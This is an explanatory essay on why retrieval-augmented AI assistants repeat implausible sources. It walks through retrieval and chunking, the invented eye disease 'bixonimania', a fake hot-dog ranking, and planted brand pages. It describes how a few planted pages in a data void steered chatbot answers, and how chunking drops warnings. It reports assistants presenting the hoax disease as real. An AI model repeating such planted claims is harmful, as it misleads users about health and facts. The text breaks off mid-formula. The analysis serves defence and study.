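# Why retrieval-augmented assistants ignore obvious signs that a source is implausible

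## What is a retrieval-augmented assistant, and what should make it doubt a source?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, an AI system that writes by predicting one token, or small piece of text, at a time. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. ChatGPT's web search and Google's AI Overviews work this way, as do many assistants that answer from a company's own files. RAG gives the model facts that were not in its training data and gives users links to check. But it also makes the answer depend on what the search finds, and these assistants have repeated claims from sources that a careful reader would immediately reject.

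The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which combined a model's parametric knowledge with a searchable index of Wikipedia. Parametric knowledge is what a model has learned in training and holds in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models that rely on it alone sometimes make facts up. It is also hard to revise, but an engineer can update the index by replacing documents.

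### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software converts the documents to plain text and cuts the text into passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Chunks today are often longer, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives a typical range of 100 to 1,000 tokens. OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens, of which 400 overlap with the next chunk so that sentences near a cut keep some of their context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing headings, dates and authorship alongside the text. A separate model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

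The system usually rewrites the user's question as search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reviewing the results, run a narrower search on a single drug. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step, in which a question about a weedy lawn becomes parallel searches on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and prevention.

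Next comes ranking. The system turns the query into a vector too and compares it with the vector of every chunk. The usual measure, and the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is cosine similarity. Written out number by number, it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

where *u* is the query's vector, *v* is the chunk's vector, and *j* runs over the numbers in each. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The system keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores. In OpenAI's worked example, the query "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969, although the two share no words. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake shares several words with the query and scores 28%.

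This formula does not measure truth. A sentence that dated the landing to July 1989 would presumably score about as well as the correct one, because it covers the same event. Many systems then use a second, slower model to reorder the top-scoring candidates, but that model also sorts by relevance. Web search is a partial exception. Google says in its guide that its AI features use the same ranking and quality systems as ordinary Search, and OpenAI says ChatGPT ranks pages using several factors meant to find reliable as well as relevant ones. Some weak sources therefore drop out before the model reads anything.

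The system then builds the prompt, the full text that the model receives. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is typical. It opens with an instruction to answer using only the supplied context, to admit when the context is insufficient, and to cite. It then lists the chunks, each with a number, a source name and a page, and adds the user's question. The instruction is meant to stop the model from making things up, but read literally, it also forbids the model from using its parametric knowledge, which it needs to notice that a passage is absurd.

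How much each document counts in the answer depends on the design. Lewis and colleagues gave every document an explicit weight. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

The first factor is the weight of document *z*, which depends only on how well the document's vector matches the question's. The second is the probability that the model gives to the answer after reading *z*. Weighting by match alone was a reasonable simplification when Wikipedia was the only source, but on the open web it would give a joke and a textbook the same weight if they matched the question equally well. The prompt template above has no explicit weights, so any weighing of one passage against another has to happen inside the model as it processes the text.

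### When a document and the model disagree

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce, as Fortune (2024) reported. Google's own account, *AI Overviews*, attributed such advice to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums. The model behind the feature had almost certainly learned in training that glue is not an ingredient, but its answer followed the retrieved documents. Researchers call a disagreement between documents and a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training, a knowledge conflict. The term also covers a disagreement between two documents, such as the forum joke and an ordinary pizza recipe.

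Trusting the model's training over retrieved documents would fail as a general rule, because the two disagree for many reasons. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) lists ambiguous names and outdated documents as causes of conflict, alongside false or misleading text. Training data also goes out of date, and correcting it is much of the reason for retrieving documents. An assistant that rejected every passage at odds with its training would be useless for news. Parametric knowledge still contributes to answers when documents are present. In one of Lewis and colleagues' tests, the model answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. Because answers can draw on both training and documents, a disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. The assistant needs some further reason to doubt the document, such as an implausibility cue, which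 is a feature of a document or its origin that should lower a reader's confidence in it.

### Who says it, and what it says

Some cues concern source credibility, which is how far the origin of a claim deserves belief, whatever the claim is. Hovland and Weiss (1951) report the classic experiment in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students articles on four disputed topics and changed only the name at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others to *Pravda*, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy. Across all topics, opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one, after subtracting cases where it moved the other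 way. The students learned roughly the same number of facts in both conditions.

The main comparison rests on 61 students, and the effect varied by topic. It was very large for submarines, but on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. Four weeks later the gap had closed, with agreement down for the trusted sources and up for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students had stopped connecting the content with its source, which could happen even to someone who still remembered the source. On that account, a reader can remember a good reason for doubt and still fail to apply it.

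Content plausibility is how well a claim fits with itself and with what is known, whoever makes it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) distinguish it from the credibility of the source. They use "epistemic vigilance" to mean the mental mechanisms with which people guard against being misinformed, and they describe two kinds. In vigilance towards the source, people look for both competence and goodwill, since an expert may have a motive to mislead. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. In vigilance towards the content, people mainly check whether a claim is coherent with what they already believe. If Lucy tells you that Gil is 22, and you thought he was a doctor, you can't accept both, because medical training takes too long for a 22-year-old to have finished it.

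When a source contradicts a listener's belief, whether the listener should doubt the source or revise the belief depends on how strong each is. Sperber and colleagues say a listener can dismiss a drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner, but should update a weakly held belief when an authoritative source contradicts it. When both the source and the belief seem solid, the listener has to think harder. They also argue that vigilance is incompatible only with blind trust, since pedestrians in a crowd rely on one another while staying alert. Some psychologists hold instead that people accept whatever they understand and reject it only later, if at all. Their evidence came from experiments in which distracted participants remembered false statements about invented word meanings as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care about those statements,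 and that the effect vanished in later experiments where falsity mattered. This reply seems good, though it makes human vigilance depend on the stakes.

A source can seem credible even when its claim is implausible. Google's account of its 2024 errors also describes a data void, a question that hardly any serious web page addresses. One of the few pages that did address it was a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the resulting answer recommended eating rocks. A check of the source alone might well have let the page through, since a geology firm looks like a fair authority on rocks, but the content was obviously implausible. To study credibility by itself in language models, Schuster and colleagues write pairs of equally plausible claims about fictional people and places and vary only the source attached to each claim, roughly as Hovland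 and Weiss did.

### Four kinds of warning sign

The plainest cue in a text's content is nonsense terminology, a word or phrase that could not mean what the text uses it to mean. The medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye disease to test chatbots and named it "bixonimania". She told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*, that she chose the name because no eye condition would be called a mania, which is a psychiatric term. The cue is obvious to a doctor, but a layperson could easily miss it.

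Methods or terms from the wrong discipline are harder to spot, because each word is real and only the combination is wrong. For example, a marketing report might derive next year's customer numbers from the equations of fluid flow. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, included this cue in their tests of language models by giving one source in a workplace discussion jargon from outside its field.

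Weak publication status is a reason to doubt a source's credibility. A preprint is a paper that its authors post before a journal has had it reviewed. Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. That is a little harsh, since plenty of sound research first appears in this form, and preprint status alone justifies only mild caution. Retraction is far more serious, because it means the journal has withdrawn the paper, often because its results are unreliable. In both cases, the text itself may read well, and the label or notice that gives reason for doubt may appear somewhere else.

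Crude fabrication covers invented institutions, impossible numbers and open admissions. Osmanovic Thunström's fake papers came from a university that does not exist and included the statement "this entire paper is made up", Stokel-Walker reports. A reader needs no expertise to understand that statement, but an impossible number takes some arithmetic. One of Pradhan and Goley's sources reports a customer-retention rate from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval (the margin of sampling error around the estimate) only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a proportion *p* in a simple random sample of size *n*, the width of that interval is about

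$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a retention rate of 75%, this comes to roughly 3.5 percentage points. The reported interval is nearly sixty times too narrow.

### From a warning sign to a changed answer

These signs protect a user only if they reach the model, the model recognises them as reasons for doubt, and that recognition changes the answer. A confession in a paper's results section doesn't help if the search returns only a chunk of the introduction. Even when the confession is retrieved, the model may fail to recognise it as a reason for doubt, or may recognise it and produce the same answer anyway. All three failures look alike from outside, and people describe each of them as the assistant "ignoring" an obvious sign, but they need different repairs. Better document handling, for example, helps with the first failure but not the third.

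Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, provide a way to measure the second and third conditions separately. Cue identification is whether a model can name a cue when someone asks about it directly. Cue influence is how much the model's answer changes when the cue changes and everything else stays fixed. In their main test, two sources disagree: the first supports claim A and the second supports claim B. One source has a better record of past accuracy than the other, and the experimenters swap the two records. Influence is then

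$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{B} \mid \text{second source has the better record}) - \Pr(\text{B} \mid \text{first source has the better record})$$

An influence of zero means that the swap made no difference to how often the model chose B, and an influence of 100 percentage points means that the model always chose the source with the better record. The model gets the identification question in a separate request, so answering it cannot affect the choice. A model can score high on identification and still show no influence. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time with an influence of 0.0 points, while GPT-6 Sol scored 100% on identification and 100 points on influence. A high influence does not prove good judgement, because the test leaves open which claim is true and a source's record is only one of the things a sensible reader would weigh. An influence of zero is easier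 to interpret, because it means that a model that could name the better source chose as if the two records were the same.

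## What happened when researchers published an obviously fake disease?

The best-known example of chatbots repeating an absurd source was a hoax, not a controlled test. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden began writing online about bixonimania, an eye disease she had invented to test chatbots. She told Scientific American that the idea came from teaching. Few of her students, mostly in medicine or psychology, understood where language models get their information, and she wanted an example they could trace from a loose mention to a "full-blown disease". Blue light from screens supposedly caused the disease, and its symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. According to ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026), she chose a mild condition to limit any harm and consulted an ethics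 adviser first.

### The first answers

The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The publication dates limit what each chatbot could have read. At least one Medium page was online by 30 March 2024, because the earlier preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), gives that access date in its reference list. The server received that preprint on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May.

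Microsoft's Copilot gave the most widely quoted answer, that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". The physician Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, dates it to 13 April 2024, two days before the server had received a paper. Kumar also dates the papers to 15 March, but the server's own record is better evidence. If 13 April is right, and the team had not posted drafts elsewhere, Copilot was working from the blog posts alone, because the thanks to Starfleet Academy and the admission that the paper was made up were not yet online. The usual account, in which chatbots read the admission and ignored it, is therefore probably wrong for this answer.

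The other assistants did no better. Google's Gemini blamed too much blue light and urged users to see an ophthalmologist, and ChatGPT helped users work out whether their symptoms matched. Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, a figure that appears in the abstract of the April preprint. ThePrint dates all these answers to mid-April or earlier, so either Perplexity answered a little later than that or the number was already in a blog post. Either way, the number almost certainly came from the hoax, since there were no real patients to count. It is the clearest sign in the case that an assistant was repeating the planted documents and not just improvising from an unfamiliar word.

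The chatbots appear more cautious in Osmanovic Thunström's own account than in the headlines. She began by describing symptoms without naming the disease, and the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. When she ruled those out, they asked about screen time, and she replied that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. They then suggested more conditions, including ordinary hyperpigmentation (a darkening of the skin), and brought up bixonimania only after everything else had been ruled out.

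The order of the chatbots' suggestions can't show whether they treated the source as unreliable. The April preprint describes the disease as very rare, unlikely to appear in triage and easily mistaken for conjunctivitis, and it recommends blue-light glasses as the cure. A chatbot that accepted everything in the paper would therefore also rank bixonimania last, and would bring it up at about the point where a patient mentioned the glasses.

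### The planted clues

The two papers contain many more clues than the news reports quote. Sorted by the kinds of warning sign described earlier, the main ones are these:

| Kind of cue | Clue | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense terminology | The name "bixonimania" | Throughout both preprints |
| Nonsense terminology | A trial with an "r-BS design" | May preprint, title |
| Nonsense terminology | Fitzpatrick skin types "Q and Z" (the real scale runs from I to VI) | May preprint, abstract |
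| Wrong discipline | A psychiatric ending, "-mania", on an eyelid condition | Throughout both preprints |
| Weak publication status | The label "not peer-reviewed" | Server page of both preprints |
| Crude fabrication | "Blue light" of 500–700 nanometres, which is really green to red | Both abstracts |
| Crude fabrication | A lead author whose name translates as "lying loser" | Author details of both preprints |
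| Crude fabrication | A non-existent university, spelled both "Asteria" and "Austeria" | April preprint, data collection and funding |
| Crude fabrication | "this entire paper is made up" | April preprint, results |
| Crude fabrication | The "fictional nature" of the disease | April preprint, conclusions |
| Crude fabrication | A source marked "Fictional Reference" | April preprint, reference list |
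| Crude fabrication | "Fifty made-up individuals" as participants | May preprint, study design |
| Crude fabrication | Money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery" | Funding statement of both preprints |
| Crude fabrication | Thanks for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise | April preprint, acknowledgements |

Most of these signs are crude fabrications. Only the ending of the disease's name really comes from the wrong discipline, so the case provides little evidence about whether chatbots notice methods borrowed from an unrelated field.

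The May preprint also has an error that takes some arithmetic to find. Participants rated the pinkness of their own eyelids from 1 to 10. The group exposed to blue light started with an average of 7 and rose by an average of 3, giving a final average of 10, which is possible only if every participant finished on the maximum score. The starting average of 7 is also hard to explain, because the trial had supposedly excluded anyone with an existing pigmentation condition. It is unclear whether the team meant this as a clue, but readers can spot the hoax without it.

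The obvious clues are mostly in places that a hurried reader skips. The abstract of the April preprint contains no confession or joke, and apart from the disease's name and the wavelengths, it reads like any other report of a machine-learning model with 92% accuracy. The confession comes in the results, just after the same accuracy figure, and the cartoon characters appear at the very end, under funding and acknowledgements. A person who read the whole paper would be unlikely to miss them, but an assistant that retrieved only the abstract would not receive them.

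Osmanovic Thunström had also worked to make the hoax look credible. She told Scientific American that she invented a university because universities rank highly as sources, and a human researcher because people count for more than companies. She spread mentions across several sites for the same reason. The documents therefore gave a model reason to trust them, through clinical language, a randomised trial and an academic affiliation, but also reason to doubt them, through the mention of Sideshow Bob. We can't tell from the chatbots' answers how much each of these counted.

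### The human readers who missed it

In November 2024 the hoax entered a peer-reviewed medical journal, Springer Nature's *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical term for dark circles around the eyes. In a passage on screen time in the discussion section, the three dermatologists wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They added that research on the mechanism was under way, and cited the May preprint.

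The dermatologists' reference list therefore contained the name of the "lying loser" and the words "r-BS design". The authors, reviewers and editors all let it through, as had whoever approved the preprints for the server. Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. That seems the most likely explanation, though the dermatologists may have read only the abstract or taken the reference from someone else's summary.

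The *Cureus* episode shows that specialists in the right field can repeat the claim when they have little reason to look closely. This weakens the suggestion in many accounts of the case that any human would have seen through the hoax and only a machine could fall for it, although nobody gave the papers to a group of doctors to see how many would object. The specialists' failure may have a different cause from the chatbots'. A dermatologist who never opened the paper would not have seen the clues, whereas a model may have had the full text in its input and still repeated the claim.

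Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the chatbots' errors worse, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the disease by name. There is a little evidence for this. ThePrint reports that in March 2026 some models were still calling bixonimania a "proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis". Neither preprint uses the term "periorbital melanosis", but Banchhor and colleagues use it throughout. A model could have supplied the synonym by itself, so the match is only suggestive. Still, it is harder to blame the models for ignoring obvious signs if they found the claim in the journal, because the study was otherwise ordinary and the only clues that the disease was fake were in its name and one line of the references.

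### Retraction, removal and new answers

The chatbots' answers were unstable even before the hoax became widely known. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT told a *Nature* journalist the condition was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then described it as real a few days later. ThePrint also found that an assistant could contradict itself depending on how the user framed the question, so a single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence about any of these systems.

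*Cureus* retracted the dermatologists' paper that same month, after *Nature* contacted the journal. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Tangermann, the reason was "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". *Nature* published its feature on 7 April 2026. Three days later the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The paper had been online for almost two years with the words "made-up individuals" in its methods section. The server has also taken down the April preprint.

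After the feature appeared, Kumar found that many commercial chatbots were answering "No, you cannot have bixonimania because it is a fictional disease". He thinks the companies updated their databases immediately. A simpler explanation is that a search for the word now returned news stories about a hoax. The assistants may have been following their sources as closely as before, but the sources were now better.

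Some of the newer answers were little better. La Nación (2026) quotes Copilot as answering that bixonimania "is not yet a widely recognised medical diagnosis" and Perplexity as calling it an "emerging term". Both cautious phrasings still imply a real condition that doctors have been slow to accept. Replies from OpenAI and Google did not directly address the problem of sources. OpenAI's spokesperson told *Nature* that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Google's spokesperson said the company had always been open about the limits of generative AI, and that Gemini advises people to consult professionals on sensitive matters.

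### The missing comparisons

Several widely used assistants presented an invented disease as real, but the case does not show that they ignored the clues, because there was no control condition. To measure the clues' influence, the team would have needed a second fake disease with equally professional papers that contained no jokes. If the chatbots had endorsed that disease far more often, the jokes would have had an effect, but one too small to prevent the errors. The interview and press reports quote individual answers and give no rates, so even the endorsement rate for the original disease is unknown.

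Another useful control would have been a disease with a silly name and no documents. Chatbots sometimes make up details about things that don't exist, particularly when a user writes as if they did. Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, while others came from questions about eyelid discolouration caused by blue light. The "indeed" in Copilot's reply sounds like a response to someone who had named the disease. Naming it suggests to the model that the disease exists. It also leads the search tool to a data void, because in April 2024 the only pages containing the word were presumably the team's own. Questions that left out the name could still supply blue light as the imaginary cause.

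The case also doesn't establish whether the hoax reached the assistants through training data or live search. Osmanovic Thunström's explanation is that models learned it from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages used in training. This is doubtful for the earliest answers, because developers usually take months to collect data, train a model and release it, and Copilot was describing the disease within weeks of the first blog posts. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine and Perplexity is itself a search engine, so both are much more likely to have retrieved the hoax through search. By 2026 it could have reached a model either way. The route affects how to fix the problem, because a model that learned a false claim in training may repeat it even when its search results are good.

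### Other jokes and planted pages

AI systems have also repeated false stories that researchers did not plant. Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, publishes a fake story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that the town held a world record for the number of roundabouts per square kilometre. In 2025 he found that Google's AI was presenting the story as fact, he told the BBC in *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*. According to TechSpot, Black had updated the article the day after it appeared to make clear that it was a joke, so the label had been there for about five years. Here too, a human had made the same mistake, since a larger publication had copied the story as news and then refused to remove it.

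In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain deliberately posted a false article on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an imaginary championship in South Dakota. He told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). The article took 20 minutes to write, and Anthropic's Claude was the only leading chatbot that did not repeat the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Claude may have filtered out the page as unreliable, or its search may never have returned it.

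A man's own website is poor evidence that he is a champion, but there were no other sources to compare it with. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, so this was a data void like the one around bixonimania. The answers also improved after reporters covered the hoax. In a comment under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), an anonymous reader posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that called Germain's article deliberately fake and described how other models had been misled by it.

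Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, came closer to a proper comparison by questioning several assistants about an invented brand, Xarumei, before and after publishing pages about it. The pages were three fake sources that conflicted with one another and an official list of frequently asked questions. PPC Land reported that Gemini and Google's AI Mode at first declined to treat the brand as legitimate, but shifted once the fake sources were online. The two versions of ChatGPT tested cited the official page in 84% of their later answers and mostly kept to it. Because Ahrefs added the official page and the fake sources together, the test can't isolate the effect of either, but it does show assistants responding quite differently to the same planted pages. One assistant said throughout that Xarumei did not exist and used none of the pages. That policy defeats this hoax, but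 would also lead the assistant to deny the existence of real companies too new to be in its training data.

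## Do the warning signs reach the model at all?

An assistant could have drawn on the bixonimania preprints without receiving the statements in them that they were fake. Ranking, splitting and text extraction can each remove a warning sign before the text reaches the model.

### Ranking by topic

Similarity ranking takes no account of where a passage comes from, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) point out in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The models that do the ranking are also poor at telling true passages from false ones. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested 12 retrieval models made by retraining general language models. Each test item had an opening sentence and four possible continuations, one true and three with a small error. After a sentence about the Telegraph Act, for example, the true continuation mentioned a "Telegraph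 Bill" and a false one a "Wireless Bill". The general models typically picked the true continuation 60–70% of the time. Most of the retrieval models picked it 25–35% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

The comparison may overstate the ability of the general models, which could have seen the true sentences in training. Even so, the retrieval models scored strikingly low. The best of those that compare vectors scored 33.3% with four options, and 26.6% when Wu and colleagues added 996 continuations from other items. They present the lower score as a further weakness, but a random guess among 1,000 options would be right only 0.1% of the time. The model was evidently good at finding the few sentences on the right subject, but not much better than chance at choosing the true one among them. An absurd claim therefore loses little or nothing in the ranking as long as it is on topic.

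Other biases may make a hoax more likely to be retrieved. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval models rank passages higher when they are short, mention the subject early or repeatedly, or match the query's exact wording. One test question asked who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One passage repeated the title and said only that reviews were mixed, while another gave the publisher's name among sentences about a Nigerian town. In such pairs, the models ranked the passage with the answer first less than 10% of the time. The researchers made the passages as misleading as possible, and the models were older and smaller than today's best. Still, a page that names an invented disease in its first line and keeps repeating the name has features that these models ranked highly.

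### A fake paper in seven windows

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives a good reason to split documents into passages. A single vector for a long document mostly reflects its main themes, so a search for a specific fact is likely to miss it. But splitting also separates each passage from its context. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of retrieval in chemistry, warns that cutting at a fixed length can separate an experiment's conditions from its outcomes. In a fake paper, the same kind of cut can separate the description of the disease from the admission that the disease does not exist.

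Suppose a fake paper is 2,048 tokens long and laid out roughly like the April preprint. Its abstract describes pink, itchy eyelids after long hours at a screen. The sentence admitting that the whole paper is made up comes at token 1,400, in the results, and the joke funders appear at the end. The software cuts the paper into windows of 512 tokens, with a new window starting every 256 tokens. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) used the same settings to prepare web pages. A user then asks why their eyelids have turned pink after a week of screen work. The similarity scores below are invented for illustration.

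| Window | Tokens | Contents | Illustrative similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | Abstract with the symptoms; start of introduction | 0.82 |
| 2 | 257–768 | Introduction | 0.71 |
| 3 | 513–1,024 | End of introduction; start of methods | 0.55 |
| 4 | 769–1,280 | Methods | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1,025–1,536 | End of methods; results with the admission | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1,281–1,792 | Results with the admission; discussion | 0.41 |
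| 7 | 1,537–2,048 | Discussion; funding and acknowledgements | 0.36 |

Wan and colleagues kept only the best-scoring window of each page. Under that rule, the model receives window 1, which reads like ordinary medicine, but not the admission or the funders. The ranking works as designed, because window 1 best matches the question.

The overlap between windows doesn't help here. If two statements are *d* tokens apart, and the window boundaries fall at random, the chance that at least one window of length *w* contains both is

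$$P = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{w-d}{s}\right)\right)$$

where *s* is the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows. With *w* = 512 and *s* = 256, statements up to 256 tokens apart always share a window, and statements 512 or more tokens apart never do. The symptoms and the admission are more than 1,000 tokens apart. OpenAI's default chunks of 800 tokens would not reach across that gap either. Overlap may not even do much for ordinary questions. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that it brought no measurable benefit on a standard set of questions, though that test was not about whether warnings survive.

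The number of windows that the system keeps matters more. If it kept the five highest-scoring windows and no other document competed, the model would receive windows 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and window 6 contains the admission. If the index also held real pages about conjunctivitis, they would probably take most of the five places. The wording of the question matters too. Someone who asked whether the disease was real might well retrieve the passage that called it fictional, so the users most likely to get the warning are the ones who already have doubts.

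Some systems search with small passages and return larger ones. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a version that matches on 128 tokens and returns the surrounding 256, which is still far too little for the paper in question. Passing on the whole document would solve the problem, but in Bennani's tests of a small Mistral model, answers got worse once the retrieved text exceeded about 2,500 tokens. The strongest current models can probably handle much more.

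### Lost labels

Some of the best reasons to doubt a document are outside its text, in its web address, its date or a notice on the page. Wan and colleagues extracted the plain text of each page with a program called jusText and left the address, publication date, headings and visual features out of the model's input. On a preprint server, a label such as "not peer-reviewed" may be in a banner next to the paper, and extraction software could easily discard it along with the menus.

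Developers can put such details back, which also improves the search. In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), adding metadata (information about a document, such as its title) to the start of each chunk raised the share of general questions with the right passage in the top five from 33% to 55%. But the model may not see the metadata, even when the search uses it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes an experiment that attached each paper's title to its paragraphs for ranking only and left the format of the model's input unchanged. Answers improved for every model tested, so a developer who cared only about accuracy on ordinary questions could stop there. The title of the May preprint, with its "r-BS design", would then have helped the software find the paper but couldn't have made the model suspicious, because the model wouldn't have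 seen it. Other pipelines do show such fields to the model, including the test environment in *SAGEO Arena* (2026).

Research agents, which run many searches for a single task, sometimes also use a second model to summarise the page. The search tool in *InfoAgent* (2025) cuts each page into chunks of 128 tokens, narrows them in stages to three, and has a small OpenAI model write a snippet from those three. The agent therefore reads a summary of fewer than 400 tokens of the original. A joke in the acknowledgements would reach the agent only if its chunk were one of the three and the small model included the joke in the snippet. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) describes a related loss, in which an answer presents a seller's product comparison as independent evidence. Every fact in the answer may be accurate, but the reader isn't told that the comparison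 came from a seller.

### What commercial search tools pass on

Several companies sell search tools that feed web pages to language models, and their documentation shows that source labels often reach the model. Brave, which runs its own search engine, returns passages with the page's title, domain name and, if known, date. The site's name and the page's description of itself are available but off by default. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists the page's address, title and date of last update. A domain name may be enough to show that a page is somebody's personal site, and a retraction would reach the model if the journal had put the word "retracted" in the title. Neither company lists peer-review status among its fields.

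The text of the page is less certain to arrive complete. Brave says it first runs an ordinary web search for relevant, good-quality pages, then ranks chunks of those pages by how well they address the query. Quality can therefore affect which pages get in, but the choice of passages within a page depends on relevance, as in the worked example. Brave's default limit is 4,096 tokens per page, enough for all of the short paper in that example if every chunk counted as relevant. According to *Extraction Parameter for POST /v1/search*, developers using the search company You.com can get only the passages that best match the query, or pay an extra dollar per 1,000 pages for the full text.

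To save tokens, recent versions of Anthropic's tool have Claude by default write and run code that filters the search results for relevance before anything enters the context window, the text that the model can read. Whether this code keeps a confession presumably depends on what Claude was looking for when it wrote the code.

AI companies don't fully disclose how much of a page's text reaches the model. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search context, but its guide doesn't give the exact number of tokens for each setting or describe the format in which the model receives the text. Anthropic sends developers encrypted page content, so they can't check which sentences it includes. Consumer products may also work differently from the developer tools. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) analysed more than 150,000 answers from assistants including ChatGPT and found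 that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved. But a page can count as retrieved even if the model received only one paragraph of it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the confession was in the input for the bixonimania answers of 2024.

Some assistants can read more of a source than the passages they first receive. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can open a page and search within it, according to the company's guide. Such a model could find the words "made up" in a paper if it had reason to check, but it might never open the page if the first passages looked normal.

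### When the hoax is the only source

In a data void, the search finds no better source because none exists. Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine, coined the term. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) also applies it where relevant data exists but is "deeply problematic". A newly invented word is the extreme case, because at first every page that contains it comes from the people who invented it. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes people who exploited this by building an "ecology" of content around new terms instead of promoting a single website.

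When little has been written about a topic, a few pages can be enough to shape a chatbot's answer. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she had assumed some filter would stop the preprints and had expected her mentions of bixonimania to be too few for the chatbots to pick up. They might have been too few on a common topic such as conjunctivitis, where a handful of odd pages would have had to outrank thousands of sound ones.

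A data void also removes the disagreement that might have alerted the model. The model has no parametric knowledge of the word, apart from what it can guess from the parts, so the documents don't contradict anything specific that it learned in training. They don't contradict one another either, because the same team wrote them all. Neither kind of knowledge conflict arises, and the agreement can look like confirmation. Suppose that a source is *r* times as likely to describe a disease if the disease is real as if it is not. Then *m* independent sources should multiply the odds that it is real by

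$$r^m$$

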